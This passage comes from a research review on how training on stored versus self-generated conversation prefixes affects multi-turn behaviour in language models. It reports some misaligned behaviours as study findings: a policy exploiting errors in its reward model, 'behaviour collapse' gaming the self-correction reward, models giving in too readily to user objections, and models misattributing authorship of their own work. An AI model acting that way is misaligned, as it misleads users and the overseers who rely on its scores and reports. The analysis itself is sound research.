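In the test, each trained model held 500 five-turn conversations with this simulated user. GPT-4 compared them with conversations in which the untrained Llama-3-8B-it was the assistant, and picked the better one at each turn. A win rate of 50% therefore means that training produced no net improvement.

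The runs used DPO, RLOO and REBEL. RLOO compares the reward of each sampled reply with the average reward of the other replies to the same prefix, much as GRPO does. REBEL takes two replies to a prefix and adjusts the policy until the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards.

Each algorithm ran in four variants. The LT ("last turn") variants train only the final reply of a conversation. MT-MIXED ("multi-turn") picks a random turn in a stored conversation, has the policy finish the conversation from there twice, and credits the difference between the two final scores to the two replies at that turn. REFUEL, the paper's proposed method, does the same from prefixes the policy produced with the simulated user. Its update has the same form as REBEL's.

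| Variant | Earlier assistant turns | Replies under comparison | What the reward covers | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-OFFLINE | Stored | Stored | Next reply | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| LT-MIXED | Stored | Policy's own | Next reply | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| LT-ONLINE | Policy's own | Policy's own | Next reply | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| MT-MIXED | Stored | Policy's own | Rest of the conversation | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
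| REFUEL | Policy's own | Policy's own | Rest of the conversation | – | – | 56.6 |

The last three columns give the win rate in percent, averaged over the five turns. LT-MIXED is static-prefix training as PPO or GRPO would do it.

### Prefix against reply

Going from LT-MIXED to LT-ONLINE changes who wrote the prefix. DPO gained 2.0 points, REBEL 2.7 and RLOO 3.7.

LT-MIXED keeps the old prefixes used in LT-OFFLINE but replaces the stored replies with the policy's own. With this change, DPO gained 5.9 points and REBEL gained 4.8, but RLOO lost 2.1. The source of the reply therefore mattered nearly three times as much as the source of the prefix for DPO, and nearly twice as much for REBEL.

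The RLOO results are hard to interpret because all three last-turn runs finished below 50%, which means training made the model worse each time. Using the model's own prefixes added 3.7 points, but this only made the decline smaller.

The reply comparison is also confounded by differences in the training data. The LT-OFFLINE runs had 205,000 training conversations and the others 64,100, and 77% of the LT-OFFLINE conversations consisted of a single exchange, against 54% for the others. Still, training on stored replies left the model below its starting point under every algorithm, despite using more than three times as much data. For DPO and REBEL, the advantage of fresh replies is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

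REBEL and REFUEL together fill in all four combinations of prefix source and horizon:

| | Reward for the next reply | Reward for the rest of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored prefixes** | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| **Policy's own prefixes** | 54.2 | 56.6 |

In this experiment, correcting the prefix distribution alone gains 2.7 points, and so does correcting the horizon of the single-turn objective alone. Correcting both gains 5.1, nearly the sum of the separate gains. REFUEL reached 56.6 after its second round of data collection, but it had already reached 56.3 after the first.

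Llama-3.1-8B-it, Meta's next release at the same size, scored 55.4 in the same test without any of this training, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 61.2. The paper's claim that REFUEL beats the larger model in long dialogues is true at turns four and five (57.2 against 53.0, then 58.6 against 55.4), but the larger model was well ahead at the first two turns.

### The gain grows with the length of the conversation

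If old prefixes cause the loss, the gain from replacing them should be zero at the first turn and grow from there. The results by turn roughly fit that. Each row shows the change in win rate when the policy writes its own prefixes:

| Comparison | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, LT-MIXED to LT-ONLINE | −2.2 | +5.8 | +5.0 | +6.2 | +3.6 |
| DPO, LT-MIXED to LT-ONLINE | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +3.6 |
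| REBEL, LT-MIXED to LT-ONLINE | −4.8 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 |
| REBEL-MT-MIXED to REFUEL | −3.1 | +0.2 | +5.0 | +6.2 | +4.0 |

Differences in conversation length could also explain this pattern. Long conversations are rare in the stored data, whereas the simulator produced equal numbers of every length. The opening reply was the training target in 54% of the LT-MIXED examples and 20% of the LT-ONLINE ones. The fifth reply was the target in 3.2% and 20%, or roughly 2,100 and 12,800 examples. A model trained on six times as many fifth replies might well write better ones, regardless of the source of the first four.

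The first turn gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. REBEL lost 4.8 points there, even though the source of the prefix can't directly affect an opening reply. Some of the drop may be noise, and some probably comes from training on fewer opening replies. So something other than old prefixes moved the score by more than the average prefix effect.

The comparison is fairest at the second turn, where the two mixes are nearly equal (23% and 20% of examples). There, REBEL gained 0.4 points and DPO 1.2, compared with 5.8 for RLOO. But only one old assistant reply precedes the second turn, so in theory the effect should be small there anyway. The paper doesn't include a run on stored prefixes resampled to equal lengths, which would have separated the two explanations.

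The case for fresh prefixes in this experiment also depends on conversations being long. The headline figures weight all five turns equally. If the turns are weighted as they are in the stored data, where more than half of the conversations are a single exchange, REBEL's gain of 2.7 points becomes a loss of 1.4, DPO's gain shrinks from 2.0 to 1.1, and REFUEL ends up 0.4 points behind REBEL-MT-MIXED. Gao and colleagues also publish weighted averages, but they weight each variant by its own training mix, so their figures can't be compared across variants.

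### The same test with pre-written questions

Gao and colleagues also ran a version without a simulated user. They took questions from human-assistant datasets and asked them in a fixed order, regardless of how the policy answered. This is unrealistic, since real users react to answers, but it removes two of the confounds. Old and new prefixes contain the same user messages, so only the assistant's text differs. The list of questions also fixes the length of each conversation, so the mix of lengths should be the same.

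They used UltraInteract again along with Anthropic's HH, trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-it, and had GPT-4 judge whole dialogues:

| Variant | HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LT-MIXED | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| RLOO-LT-ONLINE | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| RLOO-MT-MIXED | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| REBEL-LT-MIXED | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL-LT-ONLINE | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL-MT-MIXED | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

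New prefixes added about half a point on HH and 3.0 points on UltraInteract under either algorithm. The kind of conversation might explain the difference. In a multi-step reasoning problem, a later answer often builds on an earlier calculation, while an HH user may just be moving on to another question. The number of old turns doesn't explain it, because 69% of the HH conversations go beyond one exchange, compared with 41% of the UltraInteract ones.

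On UltraInteract, though, the reward model gave the runs with old prefixes slightly higher scores (0.93 against 0.82 for REBEL, 0.88 against 0.78 for RLOO), while GPT-4 ranked those runs lower. The runs with old prefixes had also moved much further from the starting model, with a KL divergence for REBEL of 122, against 63 with new prefixes. This looks like a policy exploiting errors in its reward model, so new prefixes may have helped here partly by limiting the exploitation, though it is unclear why they would.

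REBEL-LT-MIXED improved faster at first, and REFUEL overtook it only later. Gao and colleagues attribute this delay to REFUEL spreading its updates over randomly chosen turns. REBEL-LT-MIXED could have come out ahead in a shorter run.

### Why did MT-MIXED collapse?

The two MT-MIXED results on UltraInteract are the strangest in the table. These models won only 33% and 34% of the time against the model they started from, yet the same variant was the best form of RLOO with the simulated user and did fairly well on HH. Gao and colleagues don't explain the low UltraInteract results.

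REFUEL scored 45 points higher than REBEL-MT-MIXED and differs from it mainly in where its prefixes come from, but most of the training examples in the two runs were of the same kind. About 59% of the UltraInteract conversations have only one exchange, and when the random turn is the first, the prefix contains no assistant text either. If the turn was drawn uniformly, only about 24% of the MT-MIXED examples included any old assistant text. Ordinary covariate shift in a quarter of the data seems unlikely to lower the win rate from 80% to 34%, especially since LT-MIXED had old text in 41% of its examples and reached 70%.

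Other explanations for the 45-point gap are no more convincing. The stored questions may not fit the policy's new replies, but REFUEL had the same problem. This version of the experiment also penalised replies that ran past the length limit, but it did so in every run. The policy hadn't drifted unusually far, since REBEL-MT-MIXED ended with a KL divergence of 61, close to that of REBEL-LT-ONLINE. Both algorithms failed to almost the same degree, which suggests a problem in the data or the training code rather than an unstable optimiser. Until someone reproduces the gap, it is better treated as an unexplained failure than as a measurement of the prefix effect.

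### How much weight the numbers can bear

With 500 conversations, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging over five turns gives a standard error between 1.0 and 2.2 points, depending on how often a model that wins at one turn also wins at the next. The difference between two such averages has a standard error between 1.4 and 3.2 points, perhaps a little less because all the models faced the same openings. None of the gains of two to four points is therefore reliable on its own. The paper reports a single score per variant, without error bars.

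The two versions of the experiment allow ten comparisons between old and new prefixes with everything else nominally equal, and new prefixes did better in all ten. The comparisons share data, a judge and a base model, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent successes, but chance alone is not a very good explanation.

In the first version, LT-ONLINE and REFUEL also trained on prefixes containing messages from Llama-3.1-70B-it, the same simulated user that later tested them, whereas the stored prefixes contained other users' messages. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with that model's style of questioning. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because training on new prefixes produced about as large a gain on UltraInteract, with pre-written questions and no simulated user. For DPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model was also more than three times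 as strong in LT-ONLINE as in LT-MIXED, while REBEL used the same setting for both.

Using GPT-4 as the judge is another limit, because the reply it prefers isn't necessarily correct. One of the paper's sample conversations asks for the least number of square tiles that will cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. REFUEL's policy converts the second length to 877 cm and answers 933. The correct answer is 13,431 tiles, each 7 cm wide, and none of the five models shown finds it. Gao and colleagues use the example to show that REFUEL's replies are concise and don't repeat earlier calculations, which is useful in a long conversation but separate from getting the right answer.

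These tests all used one base model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may be better at checking earlier text, but it may also differ more from the model that wrote that text.

### Related tests in software agents

No exact replication in preference-trained dialogue appears to have been published by late 2026. Suh et al. and Wang et al. compare static prefixes with training on simulated conversations, which changes more than the prefix. The closest tests of the prefix itself use agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps.

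In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs. A 32-billion-parameter student model began each task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over at a random point in the first 30 turns. The student then learned to imitate only Claude's part of the successful attempts. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) includes the same arrangement as an option.

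A model trained on 961 of these mixed attempts plus 961 written entirely by Claude solved 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A model trained on 2,000 attempts written entirely by Claude solved 23 fewer problems, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The relative gain was similar for a 7-billion-parameter student. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prefixes' source, because the mixed attempts provide no training on opening turns and were collected separately.

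When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter student to imitate its own opening turns, the best result fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, about where the student had started. The student's own text was useful as a prefix, but training the student to imitate it was harmful. Gao and colleagues found the policy's own replies helpful, but in their study a reward model scored the replies, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' student just copied its own text.

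Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far the student's prefixes drifted from Claude's by comparing numerical representations of the full history at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that, even though the student had already trained on Claude's attempts. Five-turn conversations may be too short to show how large the drift can become.

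*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to operate a phone, reports a much larger gap. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on histories from expert demonstrations solved 15.7% of the tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, barely above the base model's 14.9%. An agent trained on histories with the model's own outputs solved 30.4%. But the second method also gave credit for later steps and for the whole task, and its histories included the model's reasoning, which the expert histories lacked, so the 14.7-point gap can't be attributed to the source of the histories alone.

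The same paper contains a narrower test. When the model's action differs from the expert's, the training program substitutes the expert's action in the history and continues. Lu and colleagues tried three ways of supplying the reasoning for that step: leave it out, have the policy write it, or have an auxiliary model such as DeepSeek-R1 write it. With no limit on substitutions, the success rates on AndroidWorld were:

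| Reasoning inserted in the history | 200 training samples | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 30.8 | 34.5 |
| Written by the policy | 26.9 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| Written by another model | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

More data brought no improvement when the history contained the auxiliary model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in reasoning style. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so each figure has a standard error of about four points. Still, the policy's own reasoning did better in eight of the nine combinations of data size and substitution limit, and trailed by 0.1 points in the ninth. The auxiliary model also had less information, since it saw the instruction, the screen and the expert's action but not the earlier history. This may explain the poor fit of its reasoning as much as style does.

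Using another model's text doesn't always carry such a penalty. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-instruct was trained on hard reasoning problems, starting partway through existing solutions, and it improved about as much with solutions written by a Qwen model as with those written by Llama.

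## Which behaviours does the mismatch teach or fail to teach?

A loss of a few points in win rate could come from many small differences in behaviour or one large one. The most direct evidence is about self-correction, because an assistant can only correct an answer already in its prefix, and researchers can easily change who wrote that answer.

### Correcting stored mistakes

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt a maths problem, told it that there might be an error, and asked it to try again. The model got this message whether its answer was right or wrong, as in the "are you sure?" example. Because the message never changes, only the assistant's text differs between old and new prefixes, which avoids a common confound in stored conversations.

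The researchers, at Google DeepMind, collected two-attempt transcripts from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, and fine-tuned the same model on them. One method, STaR, imitates the transcripts in which the second attempt repaired a wrong first attempt. The other, Pair-SFT, takes a wrong answer and pairs it with a correct answer to the same problem. For each method they also tried a version with added examples in which both attempts were right. The figures are percentages of the 500 test problems:

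| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

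The Pair-SFT model corrected 27 wrong answers on its second attempt and spoiled 18 right ones, a net gain of nine problems, or 1.8 points. Chance could explain a difference that small. Pair-SFT's large advantage over the untrained model comes almost entirely from leaving right answers alone.

During the Pair-SFT run, Kumar and colleagues also tracked how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts. On attempts stored from the initial model, its correction rate rose throughout training, and it rose slightly on new problems too. On attempts the model had just written itself, the rate fell substantially. This happened even though the stored attempts came from the model that training started from, which makes the mismatch about as small as a stored dataset allows. The size of the decline is uncertain, though, because the table shows the finished model fixing slightly more of its own wrong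 answers than the initial model did.

A test on programming shows the same split, this time with another model's text. The team fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python tasks. They then had it repair wrong programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, and separately had it write and revise its own programs for the HumanEval benchmark:

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Change between attempts on own programs | Own wrong programs fixed | Own right programs spoiled |
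|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | +3.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8 | −1.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | +12.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Pair-SFT made the model 12.5 points better at repairing PaLM 2's programs, while the number of its own that it fixed fell by nearly half. The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because they use different problems and every PaLM 2 program is wrong, so the model can't lose points there by changing a correct one. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so the fall from 7.9% to 4.3% means seven programs fixed instead of 13. But the maths and programming results point the same way, and a developer who measured only the repair of PaLM 2's programs would have concluded that Pair-SFT worked nearly as well as SCoRe, the paper's own method, which is explained below.

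The share of wrong answers in the stored prefixes also affected how often models changed their answers. STaR, which trained only on wrong first attempts, turned more right answers into wrong ones than the untrained model did. Adding right first attempts to the training data cut this from 19.6% to 2.2%, but also halved the number of successful fixes. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a policy that can't tell right first attempts from wrong ones. Pair-SFT fits the prediction less well, because it was also trained only on wrong first attempts but came to change its answers much less often.

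### Fresh first attempts were not enough

The source of the first attempt does not seem to be the only problem. Kumar and colleagues had the policy write its own first attempt during reinforcement learning, with a reward for the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the difference between them did not grow, and the policy soon stopped changing its answers.

On the training problems, a policy can earn the full reward either by learning to correct mistakes or by learning to get the answer right the first time and then repeat it. The reward doesn't favour correction, and the second strategy may be easier to learn. Learning the second instead of the first has been called behaviour collapse. Covariate shift can't be the cause, because the policy itself wrote the prefixes throughout training.

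SCoRe addresses the collapse in two stages:

1. Train the second attempt for accuracy while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The policy can't earn its reward by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to revise.
2. Train both attempts together, and add a bonus to the second attempt's reward of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the two attempts' scores and α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, spoiling a right one incurs an equal penalty, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

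On MATH, the SCoRe model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right answers to wrong ones, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Skipping the first training stage reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Both versions still used on-policy first attempts. In some runs the team also mixed in stored first attempts from the original model, which helped when data was limited.

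Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, reproduced the collapse on smaller open models, and their results suggest that it matters less than its name implies. They re-implemented SCoRe, whose code isn't public, and compared it with plain two-attempt reinforcement learning and with their own method. Each pair of figures gives the percentage right on the first attempt and at the end, on the same 500 MATH problems:

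| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 → 26.6 | 53.2 → 52.4 |
| Plain, one attempt | 32.4 → 32.4 | 61.6 → 62.4 |
| Plain, two attempts | 33.3 → 35.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 |
| SCoRe | 32.0 → 35.2 | 61.9 → 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 → 36.7 | 62.2 → 65.2 |

During plain two-attempt training, the share of answers that the Qwen model changed dropped sharply, as in Kumar and colleagues' runs. But plain training still matched SCoRe's final accuracy on both models. A model that rarely changes its answers can still change the ones that are wrong, and a better first answer helps the user more than a good correction.

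In PAG the model first judges its own answer and revises it only if it finds an error. Training rewards the judgment separately, so the policy gets direct practice at deciding whether to revise. Jiang and colleagues also pass no credit from later turns back to earlier ones, which they found crucial for stable training. They therefore correct the prefix distribution but deliberately keep a single-turn objective. Their result suggests that passing credit back doesn't always help, at least when the turns involve tasks as different as solving and checking.

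### How well this has held up

Kumar and colleagues' finding about stored attempts comes from supervised fine-tuning on maths and code in 2024. They knew of no major work then in which prompting alone made a model reliably correct itself without outside help, but such work now exists. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models. A second pass raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 25.5 points, even though it made 19.1% of the model's correct answers wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports the most consistent gains on tasks with easily verified answers. This agrees with the theory, in which old prefixes do less damage as the policy gets better at checking answers.

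Much of the earlier weakness seems to have come from a near absence of corrections in the training data, rather than from the source of the prefixes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's own reply, then let the model continue. For every 100 errors they overcame in a user's message, the 14 models, none trained for long reasoning, overcame about 36 in their own replies, an average shortfall of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, which means the models already had the ability to correct these errors.

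Tsui then counted words such as "wait" and "however" in public training sets. The median example had none in ordinary fine-tuning data, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the gap by 76%. However, the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

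Reasoning models do much of their correcting inside a single long reply, which the policy writes itself during reinforcement learning, so the source of earlier turns matters less for this kind of correction. But the skill may not carry over fully to unfamiliar text. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did worse when it had to continue reasoning in a format it wasn't used to.

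Two papers from October 2026 report contrasting effects of training a model on its own text. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on records of its own successful exploration. On a set of science questions, the share of wrong answers that the model went on to correct rose from about 29% to 51%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning left it unchanged. The measurement covers only problems used in training, so it doesn't show how far the skill generalises. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. When the student's text was regenerated at every step, it grew longer and came to use words like "wait" and "hmm" more than the teacher did. Training on a fixed set of text from the initial student didn't have this effect. Constantly refreshed text can therefore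 exaggerate the outward signs of self-correction without necessarily improving the answers.

### Clarifying questions are a different problem

Assistants often guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. As in the allergy example, the single-turn objective is a likelier cause than the mismatch, because an opening request has no old assistant text before it.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this idea on short factual questions, many with several valid interpretations. Their method postpones the judgment by one exchange:

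1. The model proposes several clarifying questions.
2. For each known interpretation, a simulated user with that interpretation in mind answers each question.
3. The model gives its final answer to each user.
4. The question that leads to the most correct final answers wins the comparison.

They trained three base models with DPO on the same pairs of clarifying questions. In one version, an existing reward model that had learned from single-turn comparisons chose the winner of each pair. In the other, the final answers decided it. The scores are F1, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the accepted ones:

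| Base model | Direct answer | Clarifying question, before DPO | Single-turn labels | Labels from final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-7b | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labelling replies by looking one exchange ahead improved results by 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-turn labels, with the same prefixes and candidate replies. This is good evidence that single-turn labels are a poor way to pick useful questions, although the look-ahead labels also used the known correct answers, which the reward model was not given.

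These models always ask a question, so the table doesn't show whether single-turn labels discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, again with labels from the final answers and with ties going to the direct answer. The share of requests that led to a question rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. Labels from final answers can therefore make a model ask more, but there was no matching run with single-turn labels. The Llama 2 model was also hardly better than chance at telling which requests human annotators had marked as ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%). Zhang and colleagues only "speculate" about how rating practices might explain why commercial assistants seldom ask.

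Old prefixes could still cause problems at the next turn, because a log from a model that rarely asked questions contains few conversations in which a user answers one. A new policy therefore gets little practice in using the answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model for the final reply. When they merged the two models, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. The merging may have caused that loss, but it shows that asking well and using the answer are partly separate skills.

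### Do models recognise their own earlier turns?

The harm from old prefixes also depends on whether a model can distinguish another model's turns from its own. If it can, what it learns from training on those turns may not carry over to conversations in which the earlier turns are its own.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a model's predictions show that it recognises its own text. They measured entropy, which is low when a model gives one next token most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. They compared five chat models' entropy on their own replies to 20 prompts and on the other four models' replies to the same prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before chat training. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion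 parameters and grew with model size.

To find out when it appears, they examined Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training:

| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially no |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Only when the text is in an assistant turn |
| After DPO | Yes, wherever the text appears |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Yes, and the difference is larger |

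Models don't generate text during supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so they can learn to recognise their own text without practising on it. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and tentatively suggest that training on assistant turns may make the model more confident in its predictions on those turns. Its own text would then be less surprising to it, making its next prediction more confident. The checkpoints come from a single model, and the training data changes along with the algorithm, so the table shows when recognition appeared but not which feature of each stage caused it.

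Another of their tests closely resembles training on stored prefixes. They gave the same chat model multi-turn conversations in which the assistant turns were either its own or replacements from a small Qwen model. The chat model's internal patterns for tracking uncertainty and surprise differed almost as much between the two cases as between a base model reading web pages and a chat model writing its own replies. Steering the model along most of these patterns barely changed its output, so it is unclear how much the difference matters for behaviour. G. and Lindsey nonetheless warn that recognition complicates training on text that is presented as the model's own but that it didn't write, because the model's behaviour after such text isn't its natural behaviour.

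A model that recognises text in this sense may not report it as foreign. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested such reporting separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote 1,527 trivial either-or questions, such as whether indie games or blockbusters are better, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether all of the assistant text was its own.

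When text that Claude Opus 4.5 had not written opposed its preferences, the model detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never disowned its own text. It was least likely to notice a complete earlier turn, which is the closest match to a stored prefix. Four of the eight models tested almost never detected text they had not written.

Models also often went back to their usual preference without reporting that anything was wrong. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues separated the two responses by having other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument the same:

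| Change to the inserted text | Effect on the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 disowns it | Effect on the odds that it returns to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords it | About 4.7 times higher | Little or none |
| It argues against the model's preference | About 1.7 times higher | About 32 times higher |

Style mainly determines whether Claude notices that someone else wrote the text. (Raising the odds 4.7 times would take a detection rate of 10% to about 34%.) This held for the three Claude models but not for Gemini 3 Flash, which responded to content but not to style. In all eight models, content mainly determined whether the model went along with the text.

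A model may carry on from an old turn because the turn's content is consistent with the model's own answers, whether or not the model recognises the style. Rewriting old turns in the new model's style would make them less noticeable without changing how the model responds to their content.

In ordinary conversations, models seldom say that a turn is foreign unless asked. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced assistant turns in 2,772 test items made from two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's HH. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When only told to continue, the models almost never mentioned the change. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures how well they spot a turn that doesn't fit, not how well they recognise their own writing.

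Models also relied on poor clues when judging whether records of software work were their own. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every record, including most of those from its own successful work.

### Earlier replies shape later ones

A model that usually accepts earlier turns as its own can carry their faults into its new replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations from WildChat. A language model judged that 104 of its 729 replies (14.3%) had carried over something harmful from an earlier assistant turn. In the most common type of error, the assistant stuck to the content or approach of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. In one example, code for one data-plotting method kept a setting from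 the method the user had just abandoned.

Despite the title, the conversations in this test came from GPT-4 models, not GPT-5.2, so the result shows that a newer model readily picks up an older model's mistakes. The test therefore directly measures the behaviour that static-prefix training starts from.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the 96 cases they retested in the three main categories recurred. Length alone therefore can't explain them, but the test is otherwise weak, because a reply can't repeat an old error that is no longer there. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It took responsibility for text that was plainly not its own, whereas a model that tracked authorship might have disowned the text.

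A model's own replies can mislead it too. Huang and colleagues gave four models school maths problems one piece at a time and let them answer after each piece. The models were less accurate than when they saw the whole problem at once, but removing their earlier replies recovered part of the loss. Some models had invented a missing detail early on and then treated it as given. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the difference came from the models' replies.

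In real conversations, the effect depended on who had written the earlier replies. Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, gave better answers when they could see the original replies, but worse answers when they could see replies they had written themselves. This may be because small models write more misleading text than GPT-4 did, or because the users' later messages were reactions to the original replies and no longer fitted the new ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a policy can handle stored conversations well and still have trouble with its own.

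Training on stored prefixes might teach a model not to copy GPT-4's mistakes, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that only the new model makes. Huang and colleagues suggest multi-turn reinforcement learning as a remedy, but they didn't train any model to test it.

### Disowning earlier turns and giving in too easily

Two further effects are plausible but still conjecture. Both would arise because many stored conversations contain a weaker model's mistakes followed by a user's complaint. The highest-scoring reply to such a complaint usually admits the mistake and fixes it.

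A policy that can't tell the old model's turns from its own might learn to back down whenever the user objects, as in the "are you sure?" example. STaR comes closest to demonstrating this, since its model changed more right answers to wrong ones after training only on stored mistakes. But no user objected in that experiment, the stored attempts came from an earlier version of the same model, and Pair-SFT had the opposite result on similar data. Raters may also prefer an assistant that agrees with them, which would teach the same habit even if the policy had written the earlier turns itself.

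A policy that can tell the turns apart might learn to treat earlier assistant text as somebody else's work. It could then readily criticise the old model's answers without getting any better at questioning its own. It could also disown work it did produce, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its software work. However, no evidence links that behaviour to training on stored prefixes, and a simpler explanation is that the models use success and formatting as clues to who wrote something.

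Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested finished models, and G. and Lindsey compared checkpoints without varying who wrote the prefixes, so neither study can show whether the mismatch affects how often a model abandons a correct answer. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same reward and the same scripted objections, one on its own answers and one on a weaker model's, and then count how often each abandons a correct answer. The test would need two sets of the weaker model's answers, one with the same share of mistakes as the trained model's own answers and one with more. Otherwise, a difference between the copies could reflect how often the weaker model was wrong rather than another model having written the text.

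## Can old conversations be reweighted to fit the new model?

Old conversations over-represent the situations that the old model tended to create. A trainer could correct for this with importance sampling, which keeps the conversations but gives more weight to prefixes that the new model is more likely to produce. The weights have a simple, exact formula, and with enough data they remove the bias completely. But the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the old turns, so exact reweighting is practical only if those turns are very short or the two models are nearly identical.

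### The weight of a prefix

Take the prefix before the third reply, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃). When π is the assistant, this prefix comes up with probability

$$P(x_1)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\;P(x_2 \mid x_1, y_1)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2)\;P(x_3 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

The probability under β is the same product with β in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels every factor that describes the user. For a prefix s at turn h, this leaves

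$$w_h(s) = \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\beta}(s)} = \prod_{i=1}^{h-1} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\beta(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

where s_i is everything before reply i. This is the importance weight of the prefix. It doesn't require a model of the user, and π doesn't have to generate anything, because one pass over the stored turns gives the probabilities in the numerator. A prefix with only an opening message has a weight of 1.

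The cancellation assumes that people respond to a given transcript the same way whichever assistant they think they are talking to. If users in 2026 expect more of an assistant than users did in 2023, the weights can't correct for that.

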